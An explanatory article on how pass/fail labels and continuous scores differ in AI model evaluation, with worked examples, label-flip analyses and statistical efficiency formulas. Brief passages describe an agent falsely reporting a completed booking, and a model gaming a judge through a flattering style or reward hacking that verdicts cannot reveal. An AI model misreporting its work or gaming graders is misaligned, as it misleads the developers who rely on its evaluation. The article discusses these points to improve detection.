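# Pass/fail labels and continuous scores in the evaluation of AI models

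## How a test result becomes a score or a label

Evaluators test an AI model by giving it a set of inputs, applying a grading rule to each output and summarising the grades in one or two figures. The grade for an output can be a label, usually pass or fail, or a number with many possible values, such as a probability or a mark out of ten. Evaluators often have both for the same outputs, and the two can support different conclusions about the model.

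An agent can look much weaker when its tasks are marked pass/fail than when it gets partial credit. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim through an old web portal. Its developers check the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. Their best-scoring agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available points under partial credit.

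### One item, from prompt to aggregate

An *item* is one question, task or prompt in an evaluation. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a *trial* as one attempt at an item and a *grader* as the logic that scores the attempt. The guide also distinguishes what an agent says it did from the actual result. An agent may report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a grader that checks only the text would pass a failed trial.

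Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use symbols to describe the steps from input to accuracy. A model M takes an input x and produces an output M(x). A scoring criterion L assigns that output 1 for success or 0 for failure. The model's accuracy is the expected value of L(M(x)) over the population of inputs, which evaluators estimate by averaging the scores on the N items they have.

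In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models short descriptions of 768 patients and asked them to rate each patient's risk of diabetes with one word, HIGH or LOW. One patient was a 50-year-old woman with six earlier pregnancies, a plasma glucose of 148 mg/dL and a body mass index of 33.6. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and before writing each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers took the probabilities at the start of the answer and added up those for every variant of HIGH (capitals or lower case, with or without a leading space), then did the same for LOW. They recorded the label HIGH if its total was larger, and LOW otherwise. They also kept the log of the ratio of the HIGH total to the LOW total, which is positive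 when the HIGH total is larger and zero when the two are equal.

If a patient's totals are 0.60 and 0.40, the label is HIGH and the log ratio is about 0.4. If the totals are 0.99 and 0.01, the label is still HIGH, but the log ratio is about 4.6. The researchers then compared each label with the patient's actual diagnosis and calculated how often a model had labeled people HIGH, separately for those with and without diabetes.

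The *cut-off* is the value above which an item gets one label and not the other. Here it entered very early, because taking the likelier word set it at a log ratio of zero, without anyone reading an answer and then choosing a pass mark.

In other evaluations it enters later. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI graders* describes a tool in which a *judge model*, a language model that grades the outputs of another model, gives each output a number from 0 to 1. If the evaluator has set a pass threshold of 0.7, an output with a score of 0.85 passes. If the evaluator has set none, the tool returns the number and no verdict. Bloom, a tool for measuring unwanted behaviours such as sycophancy, also relies on a judge model. Anthropic compared 16 models with it and published the share of conversations that scored at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Bloom can also report the average score,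 as Anthropic notes elsewhere. (Here a score above the cut-off is bad news, so "pass" has to mean the opposite of what it means in an exam.)

Evaluators can apply a second cut-off when they aggregate results. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first labelled every run of an AI agent a success or a failure. They then fitted a curve of success against the time people need for each task, and reported the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. They also showed that requiring success 80% of the time makes these lengths four to six times shorter.

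A score also depends on small, easily missed choices about how to average results. UK AISI's *Scorers* explains that Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has one function, "accuracy", for the share of correct answers and another for the mean of continuous scores. But "accuracy" also accepts partial credit. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, it counts a correct answer as 1, a partly correct one as 0.5, and a wrong or missing one as 0. A model can therefore get an accuracy of 0.5 by answering half the items correctly or by answering every item partly correctly. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with one correct item, one wrong item, one that crashed and one that the grader left unscored. The accuracy is again 0.5, because only two of the four items count in the denominator.

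### Where continuous scores come from

A *continuous score* is a numerical result for an item that can take many values. Most such scores come from one of four sources.

Token probabilities come from the model under test, as in the diabetes study. Evaluators often turn them into a *logit difference*, the log of the ratio between the probabilities a model gives to two competing answers. They do this because a log scale still shows changes when one answer has almost all the probability. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, used logit differences because the models gave "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 in 59% of its examples.

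A similarity score measures how closely an output matches a reference answer that the evaluator has accepted as correct. Some similarity metrics count shared words or word sequences, and others compare numerical representations of the two texts.

Ratings come from people or from judge models. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated AI output on tasks from the labour market. The researchers counted a rating of 7 ("minimally sufficient") or more as success, and repeated the analysis with thresholds of 8 ("average") and 9 ("superior").

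A score can be the share of tests or criteria that a model meets, as with the checkpoints in *OSWorld 2.0*. Each checkpoint may be pass/fail, and the score is fine-grained only because there are many checkpoints.

Some scores combine a pass/fail label with a continuous score. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a set of tools the company is now retiring, gives an example in which a model extracts a name and an email address. The name gets a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the email gets 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise. The item's score is the average of the two, so it looks continuous even though half its weight comes from a pass/fail label. An output with the wrong email scores between 0 and 0.5, and one with the right email scores between 0.5 and 1.

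### The signed score

Each source has its own scale and its own natural place for a cut-off, so it helps to measure every score from its cut-off. The *signed score* is

s = score − cut-off

and an item passes when s is above zero. The sign of s gives the label. Its absolute size, the *margin*, gives the distance from the cut-off. With a threshold of 0.7, scores of 0.85 and 0.55 have the same margin, 0.15, and opposite labels. *Dichotomisation* means keeping the sign and throwing the margin away. A *flip* is a change of label on the same item between two models or two conditions.

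The cut-off for a logit difference between a right and a wrong answer is zero, so the difference is itself the signed score. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, explains how to interpret the values in natural logarithms. A value of 0 means that the two answers are equally probable, log 2 (about 0.69) means that the preferred answer is twice as probable as the other, and −log 2 means that it is half as probable. *Layer of Truth* (2025) applied the zero cut-off to models after training on false statements, classing an answer as correct when the difference was above zero and as "poisoned" when it was below.

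A margin has units, so 0.15 on a judge model's scale can't be compared directly with 0.15 in logits. Rules also differ in how they treat ties. Microsoft's tool passes a score that exactly equals the threshold, while the rule "s above zero" fails it. This hardly ever matters on a fine scale, but it can matter a lot on a coarse one, and the simplest remedy is to place the cut-off between two neighbouring grades so that no score can equal it.

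A grader that returns only "pass" or "fail" can fit the same scheme. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models each verdict of a judge model as an unreported score compared with a single cut-off. Stretching or shrinking the scale around the cut-off moves every score proportionally away from it or towards it, but no score crosses it, so no verdict changes. The unreported score is an assumption about judge models, not a finding about how they work internally, but it explains why verdicts alone cannot show how close each score was to the cut-off.

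### Binary by nature and binary by choice

Some test results have only two possible values, so a pass/fail label loses no information about them. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, accepts or rejects a proof as a whole, because one invalid step leaves the theorem unproved. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* similarly defines a binary score as success or failure "with no in-between".

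*QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of how well judge models grade university-level proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, used six grades: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. It counted proofs graded 0.9 or higher as correct. This threshold is reasonable, since a marker may forgive a slip in notation, but people chose it and could have chosen a different one.

Many evaluations contain both binary and continuous results. Kwa and colleagues describe many of their software tasks as naturally binary, including all 66 of the shortest, which take a person between one and thirty seconds. For each task with a continuous score, they set a threshold to represent human performance. In one group of tasks, the threshold was the target score that human testers had tried to reach. In another, a set of eight-hour research problems, it was the average score of human attempts that had lasted seven to nine hours.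 Once the thresholds are applied, successes on both types of task look identical in the data, although only those on continuously scored tasks would change if the researchers changed the thresholds.

Whether a test result is treated as a label or a score depends partly on what one wants to know. A multiple-choice answer can be marked right or wrong, or scored by the probability the model gave the right option. An employee who needs an expense claim filed cares whether the agent filed it, while the agent's developer has reason to care how far it got. *OSWorld 2.0* introduced partial credit to measure that progress, because pass/fail scoring gives the same mark to an agent that makes no real progress and one that completes most of the task but omits a final check.

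### A smooth number made of labels

The *pass rate* is the share of items labeled pass. The *mean score* is the average of the continuous scores over the items. When the cut-off is not zero, averaging the signed scores is more convenient.

A pass rate can look as continuous as a mean score, but averaging does not restore the information that pass/fail labels leave out. A pass rate can take eleven values on ten items and 1,001 on a thousand, but in both cases it is the same whether the passes were narrow or overwhelming. *AlienBench* (2026), in which models invent alien creatures, gives each feature of a creature a yes-or-no label for departure from the familiar. The paper defends this choice partly on the ground that a model's overall score is continuous anyway, because it averages many outputs. That is correct for the overall score, but the average does not show how far each feature departed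 from the familiar.

A model's output varies from run to run, so each item has its own success rate, which repeated trials can estimate. Anthropic's guide gives the example of a model that succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. The success rate on an item is a graded number even if every single result is binary, but it measures how often the model succeeds, not how close its failed attempts came to succeeding.

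### Ten items

In this invented example, Model A answers ten questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The signed score is the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, in natural logarithms, and the cut-off is zero. The third column shows the score converted to a probability for the right answer, counting only the two answers.

| Item | Signed score | Probability of the right answer | Label |
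|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 0.98 | pass |
| 2 | +3 | 0.95 | pass |
| 3 | +3 | 0.95 | pass |
| 4 | +2 | 0.88 | pass |
| 5 | +2 | 0.88 | pass |
| 6 | +1 | 0.73 | pass |
| 7 | +1 | 0.73 | pass |
| 8 | −1 | 0.27 | fail |
| 9 | −2 | 0.12 | fail |
| 10 | −3 | 0.05 | fail |

Model A passes seven of the ten items, a pass rate of 0.7. Its signed scores total +16 on the passes and −6 on the failures, so its mean score is (16 − 6)/10 = 1.0. Items 6, 7 and 8 lie closest to the cut-off, and a modest change in the model could flip the label on any of them, but flipping item 1 would take a much larger change.

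The figures 0.7 and 1.0 estimate different quantities, and one can rise while the other falls. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate its *estimand*, and Li defines one for each figure. The pass rate estimates the probability that the model ranks the right answer first on a new item from the same source. The mean score estimates the average margin by which it does so, with wrong rankings counted as negative.

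In practice, labels and scores sometimes disagree. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) compared a count of flips with the average shift in probability on the same items. The two measures pointed the same way in all six comparisons of one type and diverged in four of six of another. Anyone who uses such results to decide whether to release a model, replace it or report that it has improved needs to know what to conclude when the labels and scores disagree, and neither figure settles that.

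## How scores can move while labels stay the same, and the reverse

An item's label changes only when its score crosses the cut-off. Even a large change in score leaves the label the same if the score moves away from the cut-off or stops short of it. A test's pass rate and mean score can therefore diverge in several ways.

### Two altered versions of Model A

Suppose Model A's developers make two altered versions of it and run both on the same ten items. These are the signed scores:

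| Item | Model A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +2 | +7 |
| 2 | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | +1.5 | +3 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| 5 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| 6 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 9 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **Passes** | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| **Mean score** | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Version B halves the seven positive scores. On item 1, the right answer goes from being about 55 times as probable as the wrong one to about 7 times as probable. The mean score falls from 1.0 to 0.2, but the halved scores all stay above zero. The model therefore still passes seven items, and an evaluator who records only labels sees no change.

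In version C, items 6 and 7 drop by 1.5 each, just enough to fail, while item 1, which already passed by the widest margin, gains 3. These changes cancel out, so the mean score stays at 1.0 even though the model gets two more questions wrong.

### The pass rate at every cut-off

Let P(t) be the share of items with a signed score above t. The ordinary pass rate is P(0), and other values of t give the pass rates under stricter or more lenient cut-offs.

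Take an item whose score rises from 1 to 3. It used to fail at every cut-off between 1 and 3, and now it passes at all of them. That range has length 2, which is also how much the score rose. An item whose score falls loses its pass over a range as long as the fall. So if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the change in any item's score equals the change in its label, added up over all possible cut-offs. Averaging over the items gives

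change in mean score = ∫ [P_new(t) − P_old(t)] dt,

where the integral runs over every value of t. The right-hand side is the area between the two models' pass-rate curves, counted as negative wherever the new curve is lower. The pass rate that an evaluator reports is the height of one curve at one point.

The next table counts the passes in the example for each range of cut-offs. Below −1 and above 7 the three models are identical.

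| Cut-off between | Model A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −0.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.5 and 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.5 and 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Version B has fewer passes than Model A at every cut-off from 0.5 to 4. Multiplying each shortfall by the width of its range gives 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 8, and dividing by the ten items gives the 0.8 drop in the mean. At the actual cut-off, zero, the two have the same number of passes. Version C has two fewer passes than Model A over a range of 1.5 and one more over a range of 3. These differences cancel, so its mean is the same as Model A's.

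Therefore, one model can have the higher pass rate and the other the higher mean score only if their curves cross. If the curves do not cross, the models may still tie on one measure and differ on the other.

The identity also shows how much a mean depends on its scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean score is the average of the pass rates at all cut-offs. Changing the scale changes how much each cut-off counts in that average. If the scores in the example are converted to probabilities for the right answer, version C's mean, which did not change on the original scale, falls from 0.65 to 0.59. This is because going from +4 to +7 adds less than 0.02 to a probability that was already 0.98, while items 6 and 7 lose 0.35 each. The pass counts at the original cut-off are the same on either scale.

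### Margins that shrink under unchanged answers

Compressing a model can produce something close to version B. Compression removes parts of a model or stores its numbers with fewer bits, so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and a question and gives a probability to each of several named options. The label is the option Laya chooses. The signed score is the log-probability of the original model's choice minus that of the best alternative, so the cut-off is zero, where the two are tied.

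After the top eight of Laya's 28 layers were deleted, the new scores were roughly a linear function of the original ones, with a slope of 0.11. A chosen option that had led by 4 now led by about 0.26. Even so, only 2.4% of the decisions on 1,494 synthetic test items changed.

The probabilities worsened far more. Expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, rose from 5.9% to 55.5%. Khan and Tiwari reduced it to 2.5% by dividing all the scores by a single fitted number of about 0.09, which makes them roughly eleven times larger. This changed no decisions, because multiplying every score by the same positive number cannot move any of them from one side of a tie to the other. A record of labels would therefore not have shown the correction, and would have shown little of the earlier rise in error.

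The same deletion changed 24.2% of decisions on 800 questions from public benchmarks. The original model had a margin below 1 on 59% of those questions, compared with 4% of the items resembling its training data. The number of labels a change flips depends heavily on how many items were close to the cut-off beforehand.

*HiFA4* (2026), a paper on running part of a language model's computation with 4-bit numbers, compared the original Qwen3-8B with two 4-bit versions. The comparison used only questions that all three had answered correctly, so all three had the same accuracy on them. The simpler 4-bit version had noticeably smaller gaps between its two leading answers on both benchmarks tested. On one of them, TruthfulQA, its overall accuracy was 70.5%, against 70.4% for the original. The paper takes the smaller gaps as a sign that slight changes to the input would overturn more answers, which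 is plausible but was not tested in the comparison.

### How many labels flip

If the scores move at random, a short formula predicts the number of flips. Assume that each score shifts by a small amount, as often up as down, and that the size of the shift has nothing to do with the item's margin. An item can flip only if its margin is smaller than its shift, and only if the shift points towards the cut-off, which happens half the time. So

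flip rate ≈ (density of margins at zero) × (average size of the shift) / 2.

The density is the share of items per unit of margin right next to the cut-off. If 2% of the items have margins below 0.1, the density is 0.2, and shifts of 0.1 on average flip about 1% of the labels. Items with wide margins do not enter the formula.

In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) derived this for the token that a language model ranks first, then compared how often that token changed with the *total variation* between the old and new probabilities. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, which is the amount of probability that has moved. For example, going from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.1. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, the share of positions where the top token changed was about equal to the average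 total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05.

That result does not show that labels always follow scores closely. Khan and Tiwari calculated the same ratio for Laya on synthetic items that resembled its training data. The median was 0.92 when they stored the weights with fewer bits, but 0.07 when they deleted layers. Rounding the weights disturbs the scores more or less at random, which label flips measure fairly well. Deleting layers mostly rescales the scores, which flips measure very poorly.

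Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, examined random disturbance in reward models, which score responses for quality. On each test pair, the signed score is the better response's score minus the worse one's, so it is positive when the model ranks the pair correctly. They compressed the models to 4 bits and treated the effect as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The ranking of a pair with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 16% for a margin of one σ and 2.3% for two.

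Across 30 combinations of reward model and compression method, 88.9% to 100% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ. The formula was less accurate at predicting the number of flips. Its predictions were too high for all 30 combinations, and they could be far too low for judge models. For one judge model, it predicted flips on 23.6% of pairs, but 37.6% flipped, many at margins of three to five σ. The margin is therefore a good guide to which labels are at risk, but counting the flips is more reliable than using the formula to estimate how many there will be.

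### Flips that cancel out

Individual labels can also change while the pass rate stays the same, if as many items go from pass to fail as from fail to pass. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) described this in compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* and called the changes "flips".

One reward model tested by Shewale and colleagues ranked 88.41% of 2,985 pairs correctly before compression and 88.38% afterwards. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but 119 decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right.

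A compressed model often gets different items right than its original does, even when their accuracy is identical. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public evaluation records. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different items right in 128 of those. Across all 1,707 comparisons, the median share of items that changed was about five times the median difference in accuracy.

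In the pass rate at a single cut-off, flips from fail to pass can offset flips from pass to fail. In the mean score, changes in the pass rate at different cut-offs can then offset each other.

Whether such flips do harm depends on how the labels are used. Shewale and colleagues had the original and compressed versions of the same reward model each pick the best of 64 candidate solutions for each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two versions picked different solutions on 50.3% of the problems, partly because of ties, but the final answers differed on only 4.5%.

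Labels can change even when the model's outputs do not. Singh kept one model's answers to a set of mathematics problems and changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the text. The model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Stretching the scale around a cut-off

Deleting layers from Laya roughly rescaled its scores around a tie, and few labels changed. Cole worked out how much of this kind of change a judge model can miss if it gives only pass/fail verdicts.

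Call the unreported score behind the verdict on one criterion S, and its cut-off τ. A stretch replaces S with

S′ = τ + d(S − τ),

where d is any positive number. Since a stretch leaves every verdict as it was, nothing that an evaluator could calculate from the verdicts changes either, including the pass rate on each criterion and how often two criteria agree. Collecting more verdicts does not help.

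This holds for any distribution of scores. To show that a third grade makes the stretch detectable, Cole assumes that the scores on all criteria are jointly Gaussian, both before and after the change. A Gaussian has two unknowns, its mean and its standard deviation, and a pass rate determines only how many standard deviations the mean is from the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0 and 84% of outputs pass, the mean is one standard deviation above the cut-off. The mean and standard deviation could then both be 1, or they could both be 2, which is the result of stretching the first curve by d = 2.

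Adding a lower cut-off at −1 gives outputs between −1 and 0 a middle grade. On the first curve, −1 is two standard deviations below the mean, so 2.3% of outputs get the lowest grade. On the second, it is one and a half standard deviations below the mean, so 6.7% do. The grades now differ between the curves, although the pass rate is still 84% on both. In general, with two fixed cut-offs, the percentage of outputs in each grade determines both the standard deviation and the mean, so the grades stay the same only if d = 1. Cole proves this for any number of correlated criteria. Each criterion needs at least three grades, because the scores on a pass/fail criterion can still stretch without changing its labels.

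The theorem depends on its Gaussian assumption, as version B shows. Suppose the ten-item test had a middle grade for scores between −1.5 and 0. Version B halves the positive scores and leaves the negative ones alone, so every item would keep its grade, and adding the middle grade would not reveal the change. This does not contradict the theorem, because halving only one side of a bell curve does not produce another bell curve. Whether an extra grade reveals the change depends on where its cut-off lies. A top grade for scores above 1.75 would have revealed it, because five of Model A's items score above 1.75 and only one of version B's does.

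### Testing the third grade

To test the theorem, Cole trained a small Qwen model on questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and SciBench, which contains college-level science problems. A larger Qwen model graded every answer on seven criteria. Cole estimated the cut-offs and score distributions from 8,192 early answers per benchmark, then stretched the scale of one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5, for a total of 14 stretches across the two benchmarks.

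None of the 14 could be detected from pass/fail verdicts, as the theorem implies. When answers were given one of three grades instead, all 14 changed the distribution of grades, by a total variation of 0.02 to 0.11. A statistical test on 1,024 answers, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, had at least a 96.5% chance of detecting each one. These detection rates are a best case, because Cole gave the test both exact distributions, which a real monitor would have to estimate.

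The stretches were also artificial. Cole searched four pools of training outputs for naturally occurring changes in which accuracy fell while the verdicts looked the same as they would under ordinary progress, and found none. Such changes are possible, but nobody has shown that ordinary training produces them.

Separating suspicious changes from ordinary progress requires a description of ordinary progress. Cole assumes that all the criteria partly reflect one shared factor, and that only this factor's mean and variance change as a model improves. On MATH, this assumption predicted the later grades much better than assuming no change (an error of 0.119 against 0.322). On HealthBench, the third benchmark, it did worse than assuming no change (0.142 against 0.106). Cole suggests this is because medical tasks vary so much that each criterion changes independently.

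This failure does not affect the stretch theorem, which does not depend on the shared factor. However, the theorem requires the judge's cut-offs to stay fixed, and on MATH and SciBench they shifted by more than sampling noise would explain, which is a more direct problem for using the theorem in practice.

### What even continuous scores cannot reveal

Some changes are undetectable on any scale. A model might learn a confident, flattering style that raises its score on every criterion, especially those that depend most on the shared factor. If the increases are exactly proportional to that dependence, the scores have the same distribution as those of a model that really has improved. Finer grades cannot solve this problem, because it does not come from rounding scores to grades.

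Cole constructed a hypothetical pair of models, one that had improved and one that had got worse but gained a matching boost in style. Their predicted accuracies against reference answers were 18.25 percentage points apart. The judge gave one of three grades on each of seven criteria, which allows 2,187 combinations, and each combination was as likely for one model as for the other. Only evidence from outside the judge's scores, such as reference answers or an independent judge, could have distinguished the models.

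Both limits matter for training, because developers increasingly use a judge model's verdicts as rewards. Under a pass/fail reward, a nearly adequate answer gets the same reward as a hopeless one. The reward also stays the same if training moves scores closer to the cut-off without changing which answers pass, so developers watching the reward would not notice that answers were passing by smaller margins. Cole recommends that the judge mark each criterion as fully, partly or not met, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 respectively.

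Cole does not claim that this would catch every case of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. A fourth or fifth grade would remove no further stretch under the Gaussian model, and it would add cut-offs that have to stay fixed. The experiments did not include judges that give continuous scores, so the comparison with them is theoretical.

### Numerical noise in text classifiers

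Scores can change while labels stay the same, or the reverse, even when neither the model nor the input changes. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers for tasks such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. They then ran each one on the same texts under different serving conditions, such as larger batches or less precise numbers. Repeating a run under identical conditions gave bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from the changed condition.

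A larger batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds after every addition, a different order can produce a different total. With 32-bit numbers, probabilities moved by less than 0.00001, and no label changed in 226,104 comparisons. With bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps fewer digits, changing only the batch size moved one prediction by 56.7 percentage points. Kasa and colleagues report that this movement, the largest in the comparison, occurred among the predictions with the widest margins and did not change the label.

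Most of the labels that changed were on predictions with a small margin, which is the gap between the logits of the two leading classes. Under bf16, 30.6% of predictions with a margin below 0.01 changed label, compared with 0.18% of those with a margin of 0.25 or more.

A simple bound explains the pattern, with the margin measured here as the gap between the two highest probabilities instead. Let V be the total variation between the old and new probabilities. The leading class can lose at most V and its rival can gain at most V, so the gap can close by at most 2V. If the margin is greater than 2V, the label cannot change. For example, a classifier that gives two classes probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 has a margin of 0.30, so a movement of 0.10 cannot change the label but a movement of 0.20 could. In all 375 label changes from batch size under bf16, the margin was at most 2V, as the bound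 requires. Of the predictions that moved far enough that their label could change, 56.5% changed label.

The bound applies only to the label, and using it requires knowing V. When V is large, even a wide margin may not keep the label from changing, as happened with padding. Serving software adds blank tokens to the shorter texts in a batch so that all have the same length. In the classifiers based on GPT-2, an older language model, the blanks came first and pushed every real token to a later position. Those models add a different learned vector at each position, so more padding changed the input, and about a fifth of their labels changed. Even among predictions with a gap of at least 4 between the two leading logits, padding flipped 363 of roughly 121,000. Neither lowering precision nor moving from a graphics processor to an ordinary one flipped any labels at such gaps, in 3.65 million comparisons.

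Counting label flips can also hide which of two disturbances moves scores more. Kasa and colleagues compared that change of processor, which also reduced numerical precision to 8 bits, with a switch to large batches of varying length. On the same data, both changes flipped the same share of labels in the most sensitive type of classifier, but the switch to large batches moved the raw scores several times as far on average. Many of its largest shifts were in confident predictions, where they didn't change the label.

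Those changes in score still matter to anyone who uses a different cut-off. A content filter might act only above a probability of 0.8, and a search engine might show only the top 1% of results. When the researchers changed the padding, 18.5% of decisions based on fitted thresholds changed, as did 32.0% of the places in the top 1%. Switching to bf16 changed 3.1% of the threshold decisions and 12.7% of the places in the top 1%. In both cases, a smaller share of the predicted labels changed.

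One remedy is to rerun doubtful predictions at full precision, but which predictions are doubtful depends on the cut-off. For one classifier, Kasa and colleagues reran the 22% of 1,274 texts with the smallest gaps between classes and caught all 44 changed labels. For decisions at a threshold of 0.8, they needed a separate rule based on the distance from 0.8. Using that rule, they reran 4% of the texts and caught 18 of the 21 changed decisions.

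## How much information a cut-off discards

Pass/fail labels usually require more items than continuous scores to show which of two models is better, even when both favor the same model. How many more depends on where the cut-off lies, and a short formula gives the answer for scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

### The efficiency of a pass rate

Suppose the signed scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let u = μ/σ, the distance between the mean and the cut-off in standard deviations. Let Φ(u) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below u, which here is also the pass rate. Let φ(u) be the height of the standard normal curve at u.

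Now let the model get slightly better or worse, so that the mean moves by a small amount δ. On n items, the mean score moves by δ and has a standard error of σ/√n. The pass rate moves by φ(u)δ/σ, because only items close to the cut-off change sides, and it has a standard error of √(Φ(u)[1 − Φ(u)]/n). Dividing each movement by its standard error shows how far it stands out from chance. The square of that ratio grows in proportion to n, so comparing the two squares shows how many items each method needs:

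mean score: nδ²/σ²

pass rate: nδ²φ(u)² / (σ²Φ(u)[1 − Φ(u)])

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the *relative efficiency* of the pass rate:

φ(u)² / [Φ(u)(1 − Φ(u))]

The size of the change, the number of items and the scale of the scores all cancel out, so how much information a cut-off discards depends only on its position.

| Distance from mean to cut-off, in standard deviations | Pass rate | Relative efficiency | Labels that match 100 scores |
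|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.637 | 158 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.581 | 173 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.439 | 228 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.131 | 763 |
| 2.33 | 99% | 0.072 | 1,394 |

Pass/fail labels discard the least information when the cut-off is in the middle of the scores, but even then they discard more than a third. The figures in the table also apply to the corresponding low pass rates, so the labels discard as much information when a model almost always fails a benchmark as when it almost always passes.

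At a pass rate of 99%, an evaluator needs about 14 times as many items to detect a small change in the mean score from pass/fail labels as from the scores themselves. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 items on average, and an update lowers its mean score by a tenth of a standard deviation. The expected number of failures rises from 10 to 13, but chance alone moves that number by about 3 in either direction, so an evaluator couldn't tell the effect of the update from bad luck. On the same 1,000 items, the mean score has a standard error of 0.032 standard deviations, less than a third of the 0.1 drop.

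Most of the loss comes from having only two grades. With normal scores and well-placed cut-offs, three grades keep 81% of the information about the mean and five keep 92%. Cole's third grade, which made a stretched scale detectable, would therefore also make ordinary changes easier to detect.

All these figures are for a cut-off that the evaluator fixed before seeing the data. They also don't account for noise in the scores themselves, and a judge model's scores are noisy.

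### The cost in clinical trials

Medical statisticians have criticised dichotomisation for decades. Trials often measure something continuous, such as blood pressure, and report the share of patients who "responded", meaning that they crossed a cut-off. Senn (2003) concluded that this makes trials much bigger than they need to be.

Erik van Zwet (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study he carried out with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of how much information trials lose in practice by using binary outcomes. They examined 21,435 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. The outcome was continuous in 7,224 of them and binary in 14,211. The trials with binary outcomes had more participants on average, but also had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The three statisticians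 conclude that researchers enlarge their trials to make up for the poorer information in binary outcomes, but not by enough.

The study compares different trials instead of analysing the same patients in two ways. Some of the binary outcomes, such as death, have no continuous version, and the two groups of trials may also differ in what they treat and how well the treatments work. The comparison therefore shows that binary outcomes are associated with imprecise results across medicine, but not how much of the imprecision was avoidable. The formula gives a better estimate of that for outcomes that were originally continuous.

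A developer can use continuous scores to decide whether to release a model, even though the decision itself is yes or no. A common defence of cut-offs is that doctors base many diagnoses and treatment decisions on them. One commenter on van Zwet's post answered that a track coach doesn't replace the stopwatch with one that reads "fast" or "slow", even though each runner either makes the team or doesn't.

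### Two models on the same items

The formula above assumes that the scores being compared come from separate samples. Evaluators of AI models usually do better by giving both models the same questions. The appropriate test for labels is then *McNemar's test*, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Kübler and colleagues adapted it to check whether an optimised model, such as one stored with fewer bits, is less accurate than the original.

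Each of the N questions falls into one of four groups. Both models fail a of them and both pass d. The original passes and the optimised model fails b, and the reverse happens on c. The original's accuracy is (b + d)/N and the optimised model's is (c + d)/N. Subtracting one from the other gives

loss of accuracy = (b − c)/N

The difference in the number of passes depends only on the flips, which are the questions that one model passes and the other fails. Let b be the number of flips in one direction and c the number in the other. If the two models are equally accurate, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of getting at least b heads.

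Kübler and colleagues ran versions of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. One version, FP8, used 8-bit numbers for the model's weights and activations. Another, KV-FP8, left the weights unchanged and used 8-bit numbers for attention and for the stored results that the model reuses as it generates text.

| | FP8 | KV-FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong (b) | 1,095 | 1,241 |
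| Wrong to right (c) | 1,106 | 1,042 |
| Flip rate | 8.71% | 9.03% |
| Change in accuracy | +0.04 points | −0.79 points |
| p-value | 0.60 | 0.000017 |

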